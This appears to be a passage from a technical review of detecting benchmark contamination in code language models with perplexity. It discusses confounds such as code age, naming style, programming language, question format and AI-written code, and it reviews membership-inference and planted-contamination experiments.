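Memorisation is not the only possible explanation. A model whose training data end in 2020 does not know libraries released since then, which would raise its NLL on new code even if it had memorised nothing. Gzip does not capture this difficulty, because it measures only repetition within the text. The results show that code from after a model's cut-off date can be harder for it to predict, but not how much of the difference comes from particular files it has seen.

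Across the 14 models, NLL per byte was about 1% to 16% higher on the 2023 code. In TestGenEval, NLL was 47% higher on the tests than on the common GitHub code. If the tests and the GitHub code had about the same number of bytes per token, ordinary exposure of the kind Li and colleagues measured would explain only part of that difference. Exposure might lower NLL more for very common code, but such code is probably also simpler.

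### Why newer code can be easier or harder

New libraries, language features and names make recent code harder for an older model to predict. Other changes make it easier. Developers copy old files into new repositories, and Ramos and colleagues still found such copies after removing close matches. Automatic formatters make code more uniform. More developers also use AI to write code, and Cao and colleagues suggest this explains the low perplexity of their 2023 functions.

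Their suggestion assumes that AI-written code is easier for language models to predict than human code. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) describes this as the usual assumption behind perplexity-based detectors. It is plausible, since a model generates text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and models with similar training data often assign high probability to the same tokens. But a new file written by AI can also use a new library. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found that developers who used more AI also tried more libraries that were new to them.

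AI probably wrote too little of the code in 2023 to be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues cite GitHub's statement from June 2022 that its Copilot assistant was writing nearly 40% of code in popular languages such as Python. Daniotti and colleagues' estimates for public Python code are lower. They trained a classifier on functions written by people, mostly in 2018, and on AI-written versions of the same functions, then applied it to GitHub contributions. The estimated AI share for US developers rose from zero in 2020 to about 30% at the end of 2024, and it was lower in the other five countries they studied. If AI wrote 20% of the 2023 functions and each had an NLL 0.3 nats lower than a human version, the group's average would fall by only 0.06 nats. The restriction to repositories with more than 50 stars could easily have as large an effect.

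AI's share has since grown. The 2026 journal version of the same study, *Who is using AI to code? (2026)*, puts it at 29% of Python functions in the United States. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, GitHub's annual report found that more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) opened in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. By late September, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public GitHub pull requests it sampled. The pull request figures don't measure AI's share of code, because a pull request may change one line or thousands.

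AI use is less visible in established projects. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* that the software engineer Andrew Nesbitt examined repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of commits (saved changes) openly marked as involving AI rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Ten projects accounted for 40.8% of the marked commits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in open-source AI research repositories. Both studies give minimums, since developers can use AI without leaving a mark.

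*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories (2026)* ran detectors on repositories from 2021 to 2025 and found, by contrast, that the share of code flagged as AI-written fell over time in active projects. This is hard to reconcile with the rise of coding agents, so the detectors may be worse at recognising newer models' code.

The growth in AI-written code has not obviously made new code easy for older models to predict. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) scored 80 models on newly published text and code collected in July 2026. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Jain and colleagues used, had a compression rate of 5.08% on Python, or 0.28 nats per byte. If a token covers three to four bytes, that is an NLL of about 0.85 to 1.13 per token, compared with the 0.73 Ramos and colleagues measured on Python files from 2024. The comparison is rough because the two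 studies selected files differently and the token length is a guess, but it gives no sign that Python from 2026 is unusually predictable for this model.

### Choosing comparison code by age

Jain and colleagues chose "non recent" GitHub code, which has the advantage of being years old, like many of TestGenEval's tests. Both groups therefore largely predate AI assistants and recent libraries. But the model has probably seen most of the GitHub code, and dates can't be used to measure how much that lowered the code's NLL.

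Recent code avoids that problem, but it can hide contamination if it is unusually predictable. Suppose a benchmark would have an NLL of 1.40 if the model had never seen it, and exposure has lowered it to 1.25. Cao and colleagues' 2023 functions had a perplexity of 3.37, or an NLL of about 1.21. The benchmark's gap against those functions is +0.04, so it looks clean. If the recent code instead uses many unfamiliar libraries and has an NLL of 1.50, the gap is −0.25, which is larger in size than the true exposure effect of 0.15.

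Fresh code is also scarce for the newest models. According to *Beyond Passing Tests (2026)*, the latest stated cut-off dates are in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of later code, all from a period when agents were opening a large share of pull requests. Agents can copy long stretches of old projects into new files, so even this code may not be entirely new. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, state no cut-off date. Researchers have more fresh code to choose from when they test open models with earlier cut-off dates, such as gpt-oss (June 2024).

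The safest way to use dates is to take older and newer files from the same projects, as Li and colleagues did, and score them with models that have different cut-off dates. An n-gram model fitted to old code and used to score each later year would separately measure how the code has changed. *What is the Difference Between Me and You? (2026)* uses n-gram models to compare human and AI-written functions, partly because a large language model might have trained on the code it was scoring. If 2023 code has a lower NLL than earlier code under both the n-gram model and the language model, the likely cause is a change in the code. If only the language model's NLL rises, and only after its own cut-off date, exposure becomes a more likely explanation, though new libraries would still need to be ruled out.

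## How style, language and task format move perplexity

Two files from the same year can differ in perplexity because their developers wrote them differently. Names, spacing, comments, the programming language and the layout of a benchmark question all change how well a model predicts a text, even one it has never seen. These factors change U in the earlier notation, and a difference in U between the benchmark and the comparison code looks just like a difference in exposure.

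### One function in two styles

Suppose a model has seen neither of these Python functions, which both calculate a mean:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

```python
def blend(crate ) :
    return sum(crate)/len(crate)
```

The table gives the probability of each token and its negative logarithm. The probabilities and the division into tokens are invented.

| Common style | p | −ln p | Altered style | p | −ln p |
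|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `def` | 0.50 | 0.69 | `def` | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `mean` | 0.10 | 2.30 | `blend` | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| `(` | 0.95 | 0.05 | `(` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| `values` | 0.20 | 1.61 | `crate` | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| `):` | 0.90 | 0.11 | ` ) :` | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| line break, indent | 0.90 | 0.11 | line break, indent | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `return` | 0.80 | 0.22 | `return` | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| `sum(` | 0.80 | 0.22 | `sum(` | 0.50 | 0.69 |
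| `values` | 0.95 | 0.05 | `crate` | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| `) /` | 0.90 | 0.11 | `)/` | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| `len(` | 0.95 | 0.05 | `len(` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `values)` | 0.95 | 0.05 | `crate)` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | 5.57 | | | 19.18 |
| Average (NLL) | | 0.46 | | | 1.60 |

The perplexity rises from 1.6 to 4.9, although the function does the same thing and neither version was in the model's training data. The two odd names account for 9.4 of the 13.6 extra nats, and the odd spacing for 3.7. Most of the extra loss from an odd name comes the first time it appears, because the model can copy it afterward. In a file of 500 tokens, 13.6 extra nats would raise the average loss by only 0.03 nats per token.

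### Renaming and reformatting real code

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CODECLEANER*, measured such effects on real code. They built a tool that automatically rewrites code without changing its behaviour, extending the rewrites that Cao, Zhang and Cheung had tried earlier. They applied it to 384 Python functions and 384 Java classes from The Stack, and to 324 classes from the Python libraries scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy, and scored the results with four code models.

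Their main results use Min-20%, which covers only the fifth of tokens that are hardest to predict. They show perplexity itself for only one model, where it ranks the rewrites much as Min-20% does. The table gives the mean change across the four models, and positive numbers mean the code became harder to predict.

| Rewrite | Python functions | Python classes | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add decorators | +0.502 | +0.282 | |
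| Replace names with synonyms | +0.348 | +0.281 | +0.088 |
| Switch naming style | +0.108 | +0.022 | |
| Convert loops | +0.072 | +0.001 | +0.036 |
| Swap if and else branches | +0.060 | +0.040 | +0.083 |
| Tidy the formatting | −0.049 | −0.029 | −0.011 |
| Copy in inherited methods | | −0.263 | |

Renaming had a large effect on Python functions. If the scores use natural logarithms and the other tokens did not change, a rise of 0.348 among the hardest fifth of tokens adds about 0.07 nats to a function's NLL. That is twice the 0.035-nat difference that Fu and colleagues found between seen and unseen GitHub code with Pythia-6.9B, and about a third of TestGenEval's gap.

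Part of this rise may come from losing some of the benefit of exposure, because the original functions were in The Stack and the renamed ones were not. Cao, Chen and colleagues interpret every rise as reduced contamination, but an unusual synonym would probably raise perplexity even in code that was not in the model's training data.

Tidying the formatting is more informative because it separates the two explanations. It standardises quotation marks, spaces and brackets, which lowered the median overlap with StarCoder's training data, measured by matching long runs of text, from 92% to about 63%. If exact copies were all that mattered, the code should have become harder to predict, but it became slightly easier. The tidier style apparently more than offset the loss of exact matches.

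Two other small rewrites, reordering the conditions joined by `and` or `or` and changing how a loop steps through a list, each made functions about 0.03 harder to predict. Functions were still 0.016 easier to predict overall after each rewrite, because the researchers had first tidied the formatting, which alone made them 0.049 easier.

*CodeCleaner* reduced overlap most by applying all the rewrites to the Python functions, which lowered the average from 87% to 22%. The rewritten text matches the training data much less, but the model may still recognise the algorithm. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) similarly replaces variable names in programming questions with dummies such as `VAR_0`, on the grounds that this raises NLL. But dummy names would raise NLL in almost any code, whether or not the model had seen the original.

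Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, use renaming to test for contamination. They have a language model write several variants of a benchmark item with new function names, variable names and test inputs. They then run the original code on the new inputs to get the correct outputs. If the original has a lower perplexity than every variant, they label it as leaked. This method needs no separate comparison code and controls for task difficulty.

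Comparing the original code with its variants does not cancel out the effect of name quality on perplexity. If the original and four variants were equally likely to have the lowest perplexity, a clean original would have the lowest 20% of the time. If the original developer chose more natural names than the language model that named the variants, that rate would be higher. Each case in which a clean original had the lowest perplexity would be a false alarm.

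The paper's test mostly avoids this problem. Before training their models, Li, Fan and colleagues removed every item whose original was already the easiest version, to reduce earlier exposure. They then trained each model on half of the remaining items. After one pass, the method classified 75% of items correctly with Qwen2.5-7B and 70% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 50% using raw perplexity. But the filter would also have removed any clean items with unusually natural names, so accuracy could be lower on an unfiltered benchmark.

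### Comments, boilerplate and test values

Comments typically have little effect on perplexity. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) scored 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects with 18 models, then removed the comments and scored the files again. Among the 1,516 files suitable for this comparison, comments raised perplexity by a median of 0% to 0.96% (at most about 0.01 nats), depending on the model.

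They had already removed licence notices and similar headers from the top of each file, and these probably matter more. Thousands of projects use the same licence text, so a model may have memorised it almost completely. If a file has a 200-token licence with an NLL of 0.05, followed by 300 tokens of code with an NLL of 0.90, the whole file has an NLL of 0.56. If the comparison files have such headers and the benchmark items do not, the headers alone create a gap of +0.34, which is larger than TestGenEval's. That gap comes from the model having memorised the licence, which is irrelevant to whether it has seen the benchmark.

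Repetition within a file also lowers perplexity. When Cao, Chen and colleagues copied inherited methods into Python classes, the Min-20% score fell by 0.263. The added methods made the classes longer, and many had familiar patterns or were already in the training data.

Test files can be even more repetitive. Suppose a file has 20 tests of equal length that differ only in a few values. The first has an NLL of 1.0, and each of the others has 0.2 because the model can copy the pattern. The file's NLL is 0.24, but the first test scored alone would still have an NLL of 1.0. This is another reason to decide whether an item is a function or a file before choosing comparison code.

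The values in assertions, by contrast, often raise perplexity. A model can predict that a test expects `True`, or that adding 2 and 3 gives 5, but it cannot predict a checksum (a string of characters calculated from a file). If 92 tokens of a 100-token test have an average NLL of 0.5 and an eight-token checksum has an average of 4.0, the overall NLL is 0.78. It would fall to 0.46 if the model had memorised the checksum perfectly. Scoring such values separately could therefore give better evidence of exposure than the average for the whole test, provided the same values do not appear elsewhere.

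Tests can be easier or harder to predict than application code, depending on their balance of repeated structure and unusual values. Neither Kotti and colleagues nor Cao, Chen and colleagues compared tests with application code from the same projects, so their results can't be used to derive a general correction. Jain and colleagues describe their comparison set only as GitHub code. If most of it was application code, the difference in file type could have widened or narrowed TestGenEval's perplexity gap.

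### Differences between programming languages

Kotti and colleagues measured perplexity on 161 files in each of 14 languages. Shell had the highest median perplexity in all 18 models, and Java was always among the three lowest. Go, C# and PHP were also low, Python was near the middle, and Perl, R, Ruby and C were high.

Exposure is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. All the files came from projects with copyleft licences, which require modified versions to keep the same terms. StarCoder2's developers left copyleft code out of its training data, so that data should contain few of these files except as copies. All three versions of StarCoder2 still had their highest perplexity on Shell and some of their lowest on Java.

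Kotti and colleagues also found no significant link between a language's perplexity and its share of projects in the original LLaMA's training data, but with only 14 languages they could have missed a moderate effect. They suggest type declarations lower perplexity by limiting what can come next. In Java, for example, a variable's declared type restricts which methods the following code can call on it.

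*Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025) trained 420 models on seven languages, varying the model size and the amount of data, and estimated the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. C# had the lowest estimate, followed by Java and Rust at about the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. If the extrapolation is right, more training data would not remove these differences. A Python benchmark could therefore have higher perplexity than comparison code that is mostly Java, and so appear uncontaminated, even if the model had trained on both.

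The results for unit tests in *XRepoTest* vary far more by language. These are the perplexities that Le Quang and colleagues report for existing tests from the benchmark's repositories:

| Model | Go | Julia | PHP | Rust | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder-9B | 3.76 | 4.51 | 4.53 | 5.78 | 26.94 |
| Codestral-22B | 3.52 | 4.40 | 4.81 | 6.11 | 32.74 |

They suggest that the models had seen much less Ruby test code, though they judged the risk of leakage low for all five languages. With either model, Ruby's NLL is at least 1.5 nats above that of the next language, Rust, a gap about seven times TestGenEval's. Their only comparison code outside Python came from McEval, a benchmark in 40 languages, and they report one overall perplexity per model for it (2.74 with Yi-Coder and 2.91 with Codestral), not one per language. Without a separate figure for other Ruby tests, there is no way to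 tell how much of Ruby's gap comes from exposure.

Ruby was also one of the harder languages in Kotti and colleagues' sample, and it stayed near the bottom of the ranking when they repeated it on a second set of files. The kind of test may add to the difference. Ruby projects often use RSpec, a testing framework in which each test is a short block with a description in English. If Le Quang and colleagues scored the blocks separately, the model would have had little context for predicting each block.

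The perplexities for Go, Julia, PHP and Rust do not look especially high. With Codestral, all four are below TestGenEval's 6.92, and with Yi-Coder, only Rust is above TestGenEval's 5.44. TestGenEval comes from popular repositories that many developers use for training. The comparison shows why the level of perplexity cannot establish that the tests in these four languages are clean, but it does not prove that they are contaminated, because TestGenEval is in Python.

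Averaging perplexity across languages makes the benchmark look less predictable than most of it is. Le Quang and colleagues give an average perplexity of 9.10 for Yi-Coder, although all five languages except Ruby are below 6. The geometric mean is 6.5, and leaving out Ruby gives 4.6.

### Code turned into multiple-choice questions

A change of format can change perplexity even when the material stays the same. *CodeReviewQA* has 900 reviews in which a developer comments on code and its author then revises it. In the original task, a model must write the revision, while in the new version it answers multiple-choice questions about the type of change, the lines to alter and the correct result.

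The researchers measured perplexity and 5-gram accuracy on both versions and on two earlier benchmarks, CodeReviewer and the newer CodeReview-New. CodeReview-New supplied most of the 900 reviews.

| Text | Llama 3.1 70B perplexity | Llama 5-gram accuracy | Qwen2.5 72B perplexity | Qwen 5-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | 4.1 | 28.1% | 3.6 | 30.7% |
| CodeReview-New | 4.4 | 40.3% | 3.9 | 42.6% |
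| *CodeReviewQA*, original task | 4.5 | 40.3% | 4.1 | 42.0% |
| *CodeReviewQA*, multiple choice | 6.0 | 25.1% | 5.4 | 26.8% |

Turning the reviews into multiple-choice questions raised NLL by 0.29 nats for Llama and 0.28 for Qwen, more than the whole gap in TestGenEval. The researchers conclude that multiple-choice questions reduce the effects of contamination. But each model had the same training history in both measurements, including any exposure to the original reviews.

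The new format would probably have raised perplexity for unseen reviews too. In the original task, the revised code follows the old code, so the model can copy most of the revision from the old code. The multiple-choice version adds answer options, some with deliberately unlikely code. To write wrong revisions, the researchers had another model find the most surprising part of the correct revision and replace it with varied alternatives. They set that model to produce very random output.

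Applying the same conversion to reviews written after the models' cut-off dates could separate the two effects. If their NLL also rose by about 0.29 nats, the format would explain the increase. If it rose by only 0.10, the other 0.19 of the original increase might reflect memorised wording that no longer helped. *CodeReviewQA* acknowledges that its questions leave the content unchanged, so a model could still benefit from having learned what a review was about.

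They also interpret failures on the new questions as evidence of memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B failed at least one question for 49% of the reviews whose revisions it had reproduced exactly. Some of those revisions may have come from memory, but the scoring was strict. With four options, a model had to choose correctly in all 24 possible orders, so a model that understood the review could still fail because it was sensitive to the order of the answers.

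Perplexity and 5-gram accuracy give opposite results on the two older benchmarks. The researchers propose that the models learned the general patterns of older reviews early in training and memorized the exact wording of newer ones later. They describe the perplexity difference as large, but it is only 0.07 to 0.08 nats. The benchmarks also cover different numbers of languages, 9 and 16. A different mix of languages, or revisions that copy more of the old code, could produce the same results without any difference in exposure.

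*CodeMMLU* makes a similar inference from a wider range of material. Many of its nearly 20,000 questions come from public programming quizzes. The rest adapt existing code from sources including HumanEval, QuixBugs, the practice site LeetCode and CodeNet, IBM's large collection of programming solutions. The paper treats higher perplexity as better and takes the differences in perplexity between CodeMMLU and two older benchmarks, CodeScope and CodeApex, as evidence that the new benchmark is reliable.

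Those differences depend heavily on the model. *CodeMMLU*'s perplexity was 16.3 with Mistral 7B, 57.4 with DeepSeek-Coder 7B, 197 with Llama 3.1 8B and 1,419 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Mistral's perplexity on CodeApex was almost the same, at 16.1. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's NLL on the new CodeMMLU questions was about 4.5 nats above Mistral's, but its perplexity on CodeScope was lower than Mistral's. Exposure probably doesn't explain such a large reversal. The layout of the questions may have affected the models differently, or a few extreme items may have dominated the average if the researchers averaged perplexities instead of their logarithms.

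Combining code with instructions and several answers in one question could also raise perplexity, because the added prose may be harder to predict than the code. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) found that models generally had a lower loss on code than on ordinary language, across a wide range of model sizes and amounts of data.

Some of the original material in *CodeMMLU* was certainly public, including HumanEval and QuixBugs. These two benchmarks supply only about 240 of its questions, so its average perplexity is weak evidence about them. A high average therefore does not mean that all the material is new.

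Format can also change accuracy. On *CodeMMLU*'s versions of the HumanEval problems, CodeLlama-7B-Python chose correctly 90% of the time when the right answer was B and never when it was A, even though its exposure to HumanEval was the same in both cases.

### What to match besides length

At minimum, the benchmark and the comparison text must use the same programming language and be the same kind of text. Test functions should be compared with other test functions, preferably from projects that use the same testing framework, and multiple-choice questions with other multiple-choice questions whose answer options are written in the same way.

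The code should also come from similar fields, since plotting code and web code use different libraries and names. In *XRepoTest*, about 90% of the Julia functions come from scientific computing projects, while the Ruby functions come mainly from web and testing projects. Comparing its Julia and Ruby functions would therefore partly measure differences between fields.

Style is easier to control. Researchers can remove licence headers from both the benchmark and the public code and run all of it through the same formatter. If the perplexity gap then disappears, the formatting or headers may have caused it. But reformatting can also break exact matches with the training data, which could shrink a gap caused by exposure, so researchers should keep the original results too.

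Popularity affects both U and E. A model's training data may include a popular project's names in documentation and discussions, as well as many copies of its files. The seen comparison code should therefore come from projects about as widely used and copied as those in the benchmark. The fresh comparison code is harder to match because new projects have had little time to become popular.

Newly written files from the benchmark's own repositories would match on almost all of these points. If there are too few, researchers can use several sets of newly written code from similar projects. If the NLLs of those sets differ by 0.2 nats, a benchmark gap of 0.1 nats is too small to attribute to exposure. The spread also gives a minimum for r, the mismatch in U that researchers should allow for.

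## Tests on models whose training data are known

Matching the comparison code more closely makes a false result less likely, but researchers can measure how often a detector is right only if they know what the model trained on. They can use one of the few models whose developers published the training data, or add benchmark items to a model's training data and hold back similar items for comparison.

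### Separating seen text from unseen text

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on the Pythia models, which trained on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. For each source of text, the paper used 1,000 documents from the Pile's training split and 1,000 from its test split, keeping at most the first 200 words of each. Both groups come from the same source and period, so U (the NLL without exposure) should be about equal for the two groups.

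The simplest detector uses only the model's loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the text. On most sources it did little better than guessing. For Pythia-12B, its AUC was 0.516 on Wikipedia, 0.527 on arXiv papers and 0.506 on medical papers. Min-K% and the other detectors also stayed below 0.6. GitHub code was the exception, with AUCs for loss between 0.629 and 0.707 across six model sizes.

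Duan and colleagues doubt that code is easier to detect, and suspect that one of their own filters made it appear so. They had dropped any test document that shared more than 80% of its 13-word runs with the training data, to keep near-copies of training documents out of the unseen group. Code repeats licence notices, function definitions and standard syntax so often that few unseen GitHub files passed, and those that did were atypical. On average, 77% of the seven-word runs in unseen GitHub files also occur in the training data, compared with 41% for medical papers.

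They then tightened the filter so that unseen documents shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. The table gives AUCs for Pythia-12B. The reference detector subtracts the loss of a second model, StableLM, to allow for some documents being harder to predict than others.

| Text | Loss, original filter | Loss, strict filter | Reference, original filter | Reference, strict filter |
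|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| arXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 |

The filter changed only the unseen texts, so stronger memorisation cannot explain the higher AUCs. On GitHub, subtracting the loss of the reference model, StableLM, also removes most of the advantage, as expected if the unseen files were simply harder to predict. However, StableLM's training data overlap with the Pile, so the subtraction may also remove some of the effect of exposure. Fu and colleagues found an AUC of 0.508 for perplexity on GitHub code with Pythia-6.9B, which is probably a fairer estimate than the 0.672 that Duan and colleagues found with a Pythia model of the same size.

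Later results have the same problem. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.82 for loss on GitHub code with a 70-million-parameter model, and up to 0.87 for its own detector. But a baseline labelled "Blind", which presumably classifies the texts without the model's output, also scored 0.82.

These AUCs are for single texts, whereas the perplexity check compares averages, which can bring out a difference too small to see in one item. Suppose the NLLs in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then:

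d = √2 × z

Here z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with a probability equal to the AUC. For an AUC of 0.508, z is 0.020 and d is 0.028. Shihab and colleagues' formula for the number of items, doubled because both averages are now estimates, becomes:

items per group ≈ 2 × (2.49 ÷ d)²

That comes to about 15,000 items in each group. With ten items in each group, the AUC would have to be about 0.78 for the test to detect a difference. If the standard deviation is 0.3 nats, a d of 0.028 is a difference of less than 0.01 nats. A mismatch in U of that size could hide the effect or imitate it.

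### Test sets split by date

Many published tests of detectors use dates to choose unseen text, just as fresh comparison code is chosen by date. Duan and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia experiment with a different unseen group of articles, created from August 2023 onwards. The training articles dated from before March 2020. For Pythia-12B, the AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680 for loss and from 0.579 to 0.796 for the reference detector. The new articles shared an average of 13.9% of their seven-word runs with the training data, compared with 39.3% for the original unseen articles.

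The effect grew with time on arXiv papers, where the AUC rose from 0.723 when the unseen papers came from August 2020 to 0.795 when they came from June 2023. Overlap with the training data fell only from 22.7% to 20.5% between those dates, so word overlap does not fully explain the increase. Duan and colleagues suggest that topics had shifted and that newer papers contained telltale dates, references and terms. New libraries and version numbers could have the same effect in code.

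They also tested whether a threshold set on new texts works on older ones. A loss threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the new Wikipedia articles as training data also wrongly flagged 9.8% of the original unseen articles. When they allowed 10% false positives on the new articles, the rate on the original ones was 30%. A researcher who sets a threshold with new code could similarly call an old benchmark contaminated because of its age.

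Small edits to a training text can also make the loss detector miss it. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token of each text with a random one, the detector flagged none of the altered texts at any threshold they tried. A very unlikely token might add 10 nats to a text's total loss, or 0.04 nats per token in a text of 250 tokens. That is slightly more than the difference of 0.035 that Fu and colleagues found between seen and unseen GitHub code. Even when 5% of the tokens were replaced with ones of similar meaning, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of the texts at a threshold that flags 5% of unseen texts.

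### Copies, model size and later training

Most large models go through their training data about once, which helps explain the weak results on the Pile. Duan and colleagues also tested models with 2.8 billion parameters that had made one to 14 passes over their data, and AUCs rose roughly in proportion to the number of passes. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the AUCs.

Researchers can study contamination more exactly by planting it in the training data. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and divided them into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They added some groups to the training data between 4 and 144 times and held back another group of 10,000 questions. They also removed near-duplicates so that training on one question would not reveal the answer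 to another.

The table shows the percentage of questions that models of four sizes answered correctly. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling rule.

| Parameters | Held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
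| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 percentage points to the smallest model's accuracy and 15 or 16 points to that of the two largest. More training data reduced the gain. With twice the Chinchilla amount of data, 12 copies added 18 points to the smallest model's accuracy, but with 15 times that amount the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

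In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues added the questions only during an early stretch of training. The difference in loss between planted and held-back questions peaked at the end of that stretch, then shrank as the model trained on new text. They describe even questions seen 144 times as forgotten after further training equal to five times the Chinchilla amount. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant, as it reports was also true in the original experiment. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may differ systematically, so unequal difficulty may be a problem even in a planned experiment.

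Larger models also forget benchmark questions as training continues. Bordt and colleagues trained a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model, on benchmark questions four times, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal training for 13% of the remaining steps, and the gain shrank by 87%, to about 2 points.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times the Chinchilla amount for a model of its size. By these standards, that is enough training to forget early examples. If a TestGenEval file appeared only a few times early in training, its NLL might now be almost the same as if it had never appeared. A file with copies in many repositories is more likely to still have a lower NLL, because models retained examples best when the copies were spread throughout training.

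A more recent experiment suggests that training on a single copy of a test set can lower a model's loss on it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They fitted a curve to the losses of the models trained on no copies and estimated that, even with unlimited computing power, such models would not reach a loss below 3.594 on MATH. Almost every model trained on one copy had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, the estimated limit was 0.0347, a perplexity of about 1.04.

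Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with research finding little memorisation from a single exposure. The test set's share of the training data may explain part of the difference. One copy is 1.4 million tokens, or about 0.02% of the largest model's training data. In 15 trillion tokens, its share would be about 2,000 times smaller. The choice of control may also matter. A copy of MATH contains thousands of solutions in the same style, so a model could learn to predict such solutions without memorising any particular one. Because the clean models never saw the test set, comparing against them combines the effects of learning the style and memorising specific solutions. Holding back questions from the same benchmarks, as Bordt and colleagues did, separates these effects better.

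Fine-tuning can weaken the evidence further. Training on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test-set loss of models previously trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, as expected, but raised it for models trained on more than ten, apparently because they forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned general skills. An instruction-tuned model may therefore show a smaller effect of contamination than its base model.

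### Using the benchmark as its own reference

Some recent detectors don't use outside comparison code. *SrDetection*, described earlier, compares each item with renamed versions of itself, and it did much better than plain perplexity in a test with planted APPS problems. Li and colleagues report that after one pass over the planted problems, plain perplexity's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 34.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 33.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

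Plain perplexity's F1 scores are so low mainly because of the thresholds. With two equal groups, a detector that gives every item the same label has an F1 of 33.3, averaged over the two classes, so plain perplexity must have labelled nearly everything alike. If the paper's scores are perplexities with the sign reversed, as they appear to be, the thresholds were between 22 and 86. These are far above the perplexities in the paper's example, which are 1.71 for a leaked solution and 2.03 to 2.76 for its ten variants. When Li and colleagues doubled the proportion of web text in Qwen's extra training, plain perplexity's F1 rose from 34 to 60, which is easier to explain by a change of threshold than by a change in memorisation. Comparing AUCs, which need no threshold, would have been fairer.

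*SrDetection* improves with more variants. For Qwen after one pass, F1 rose from 69.3 with three variants to 74.8 with ten. By chance, a clean original would have the lowest perplexity 25% of the time with three variants but only 9% with ten. Another version, for models whose probabilities are hidden, gives the model the start of each program and measures how much of the true ending it reproduces. After one pass this version was close to guessing, with F1 scores of 53 and 50, but after five passes it reached 82 and 79.

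Li and colleagues also applied the perplexity version to 15 public models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged 70% of APPS, 71% of HumanEval, 8.5% of MBPP and 93% of BigCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks call many different library functions. The MBPP figure is about what chance would produce. MBPP's solutions contain clumsy names such as `get_Min_Squares`, so a renamed version may well be easier to predict than the original, even if the model has seen the original. Rates above 90% on BigCodeBench could be due to contamination, or to original names that are consistently more natural than their replacements. The planted test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its initial filter had removed problems with such names.

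CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, compares a model's predictions with and without an example. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, score each item alone, then score it again with another item from the same dataset in front of it. For an unseen dataset, the extra item usually helps, since it shows the model the format and vocabulary. For a memorised dataset, it adds little and may disrupt recall. The contamination score is the percentage of items that become harder to predict:

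contamination score = 100 × (items with a higher NLL after the example ÷ all items)

The researchers leave out the first ten tokens of each item, where the change of text has the most effect, and average over five random choices of example. They treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence.

CoDeC was tested on 13 models with known training data. The seen datasets included GitHub files from the Pile and code from The Stack, and the unseen ones included HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The AUC for whole datasets, with code and other text combined, was 0.999 for CoDeC, compared with 0.757 for plain loss, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.896 for loss scaled by zlib.

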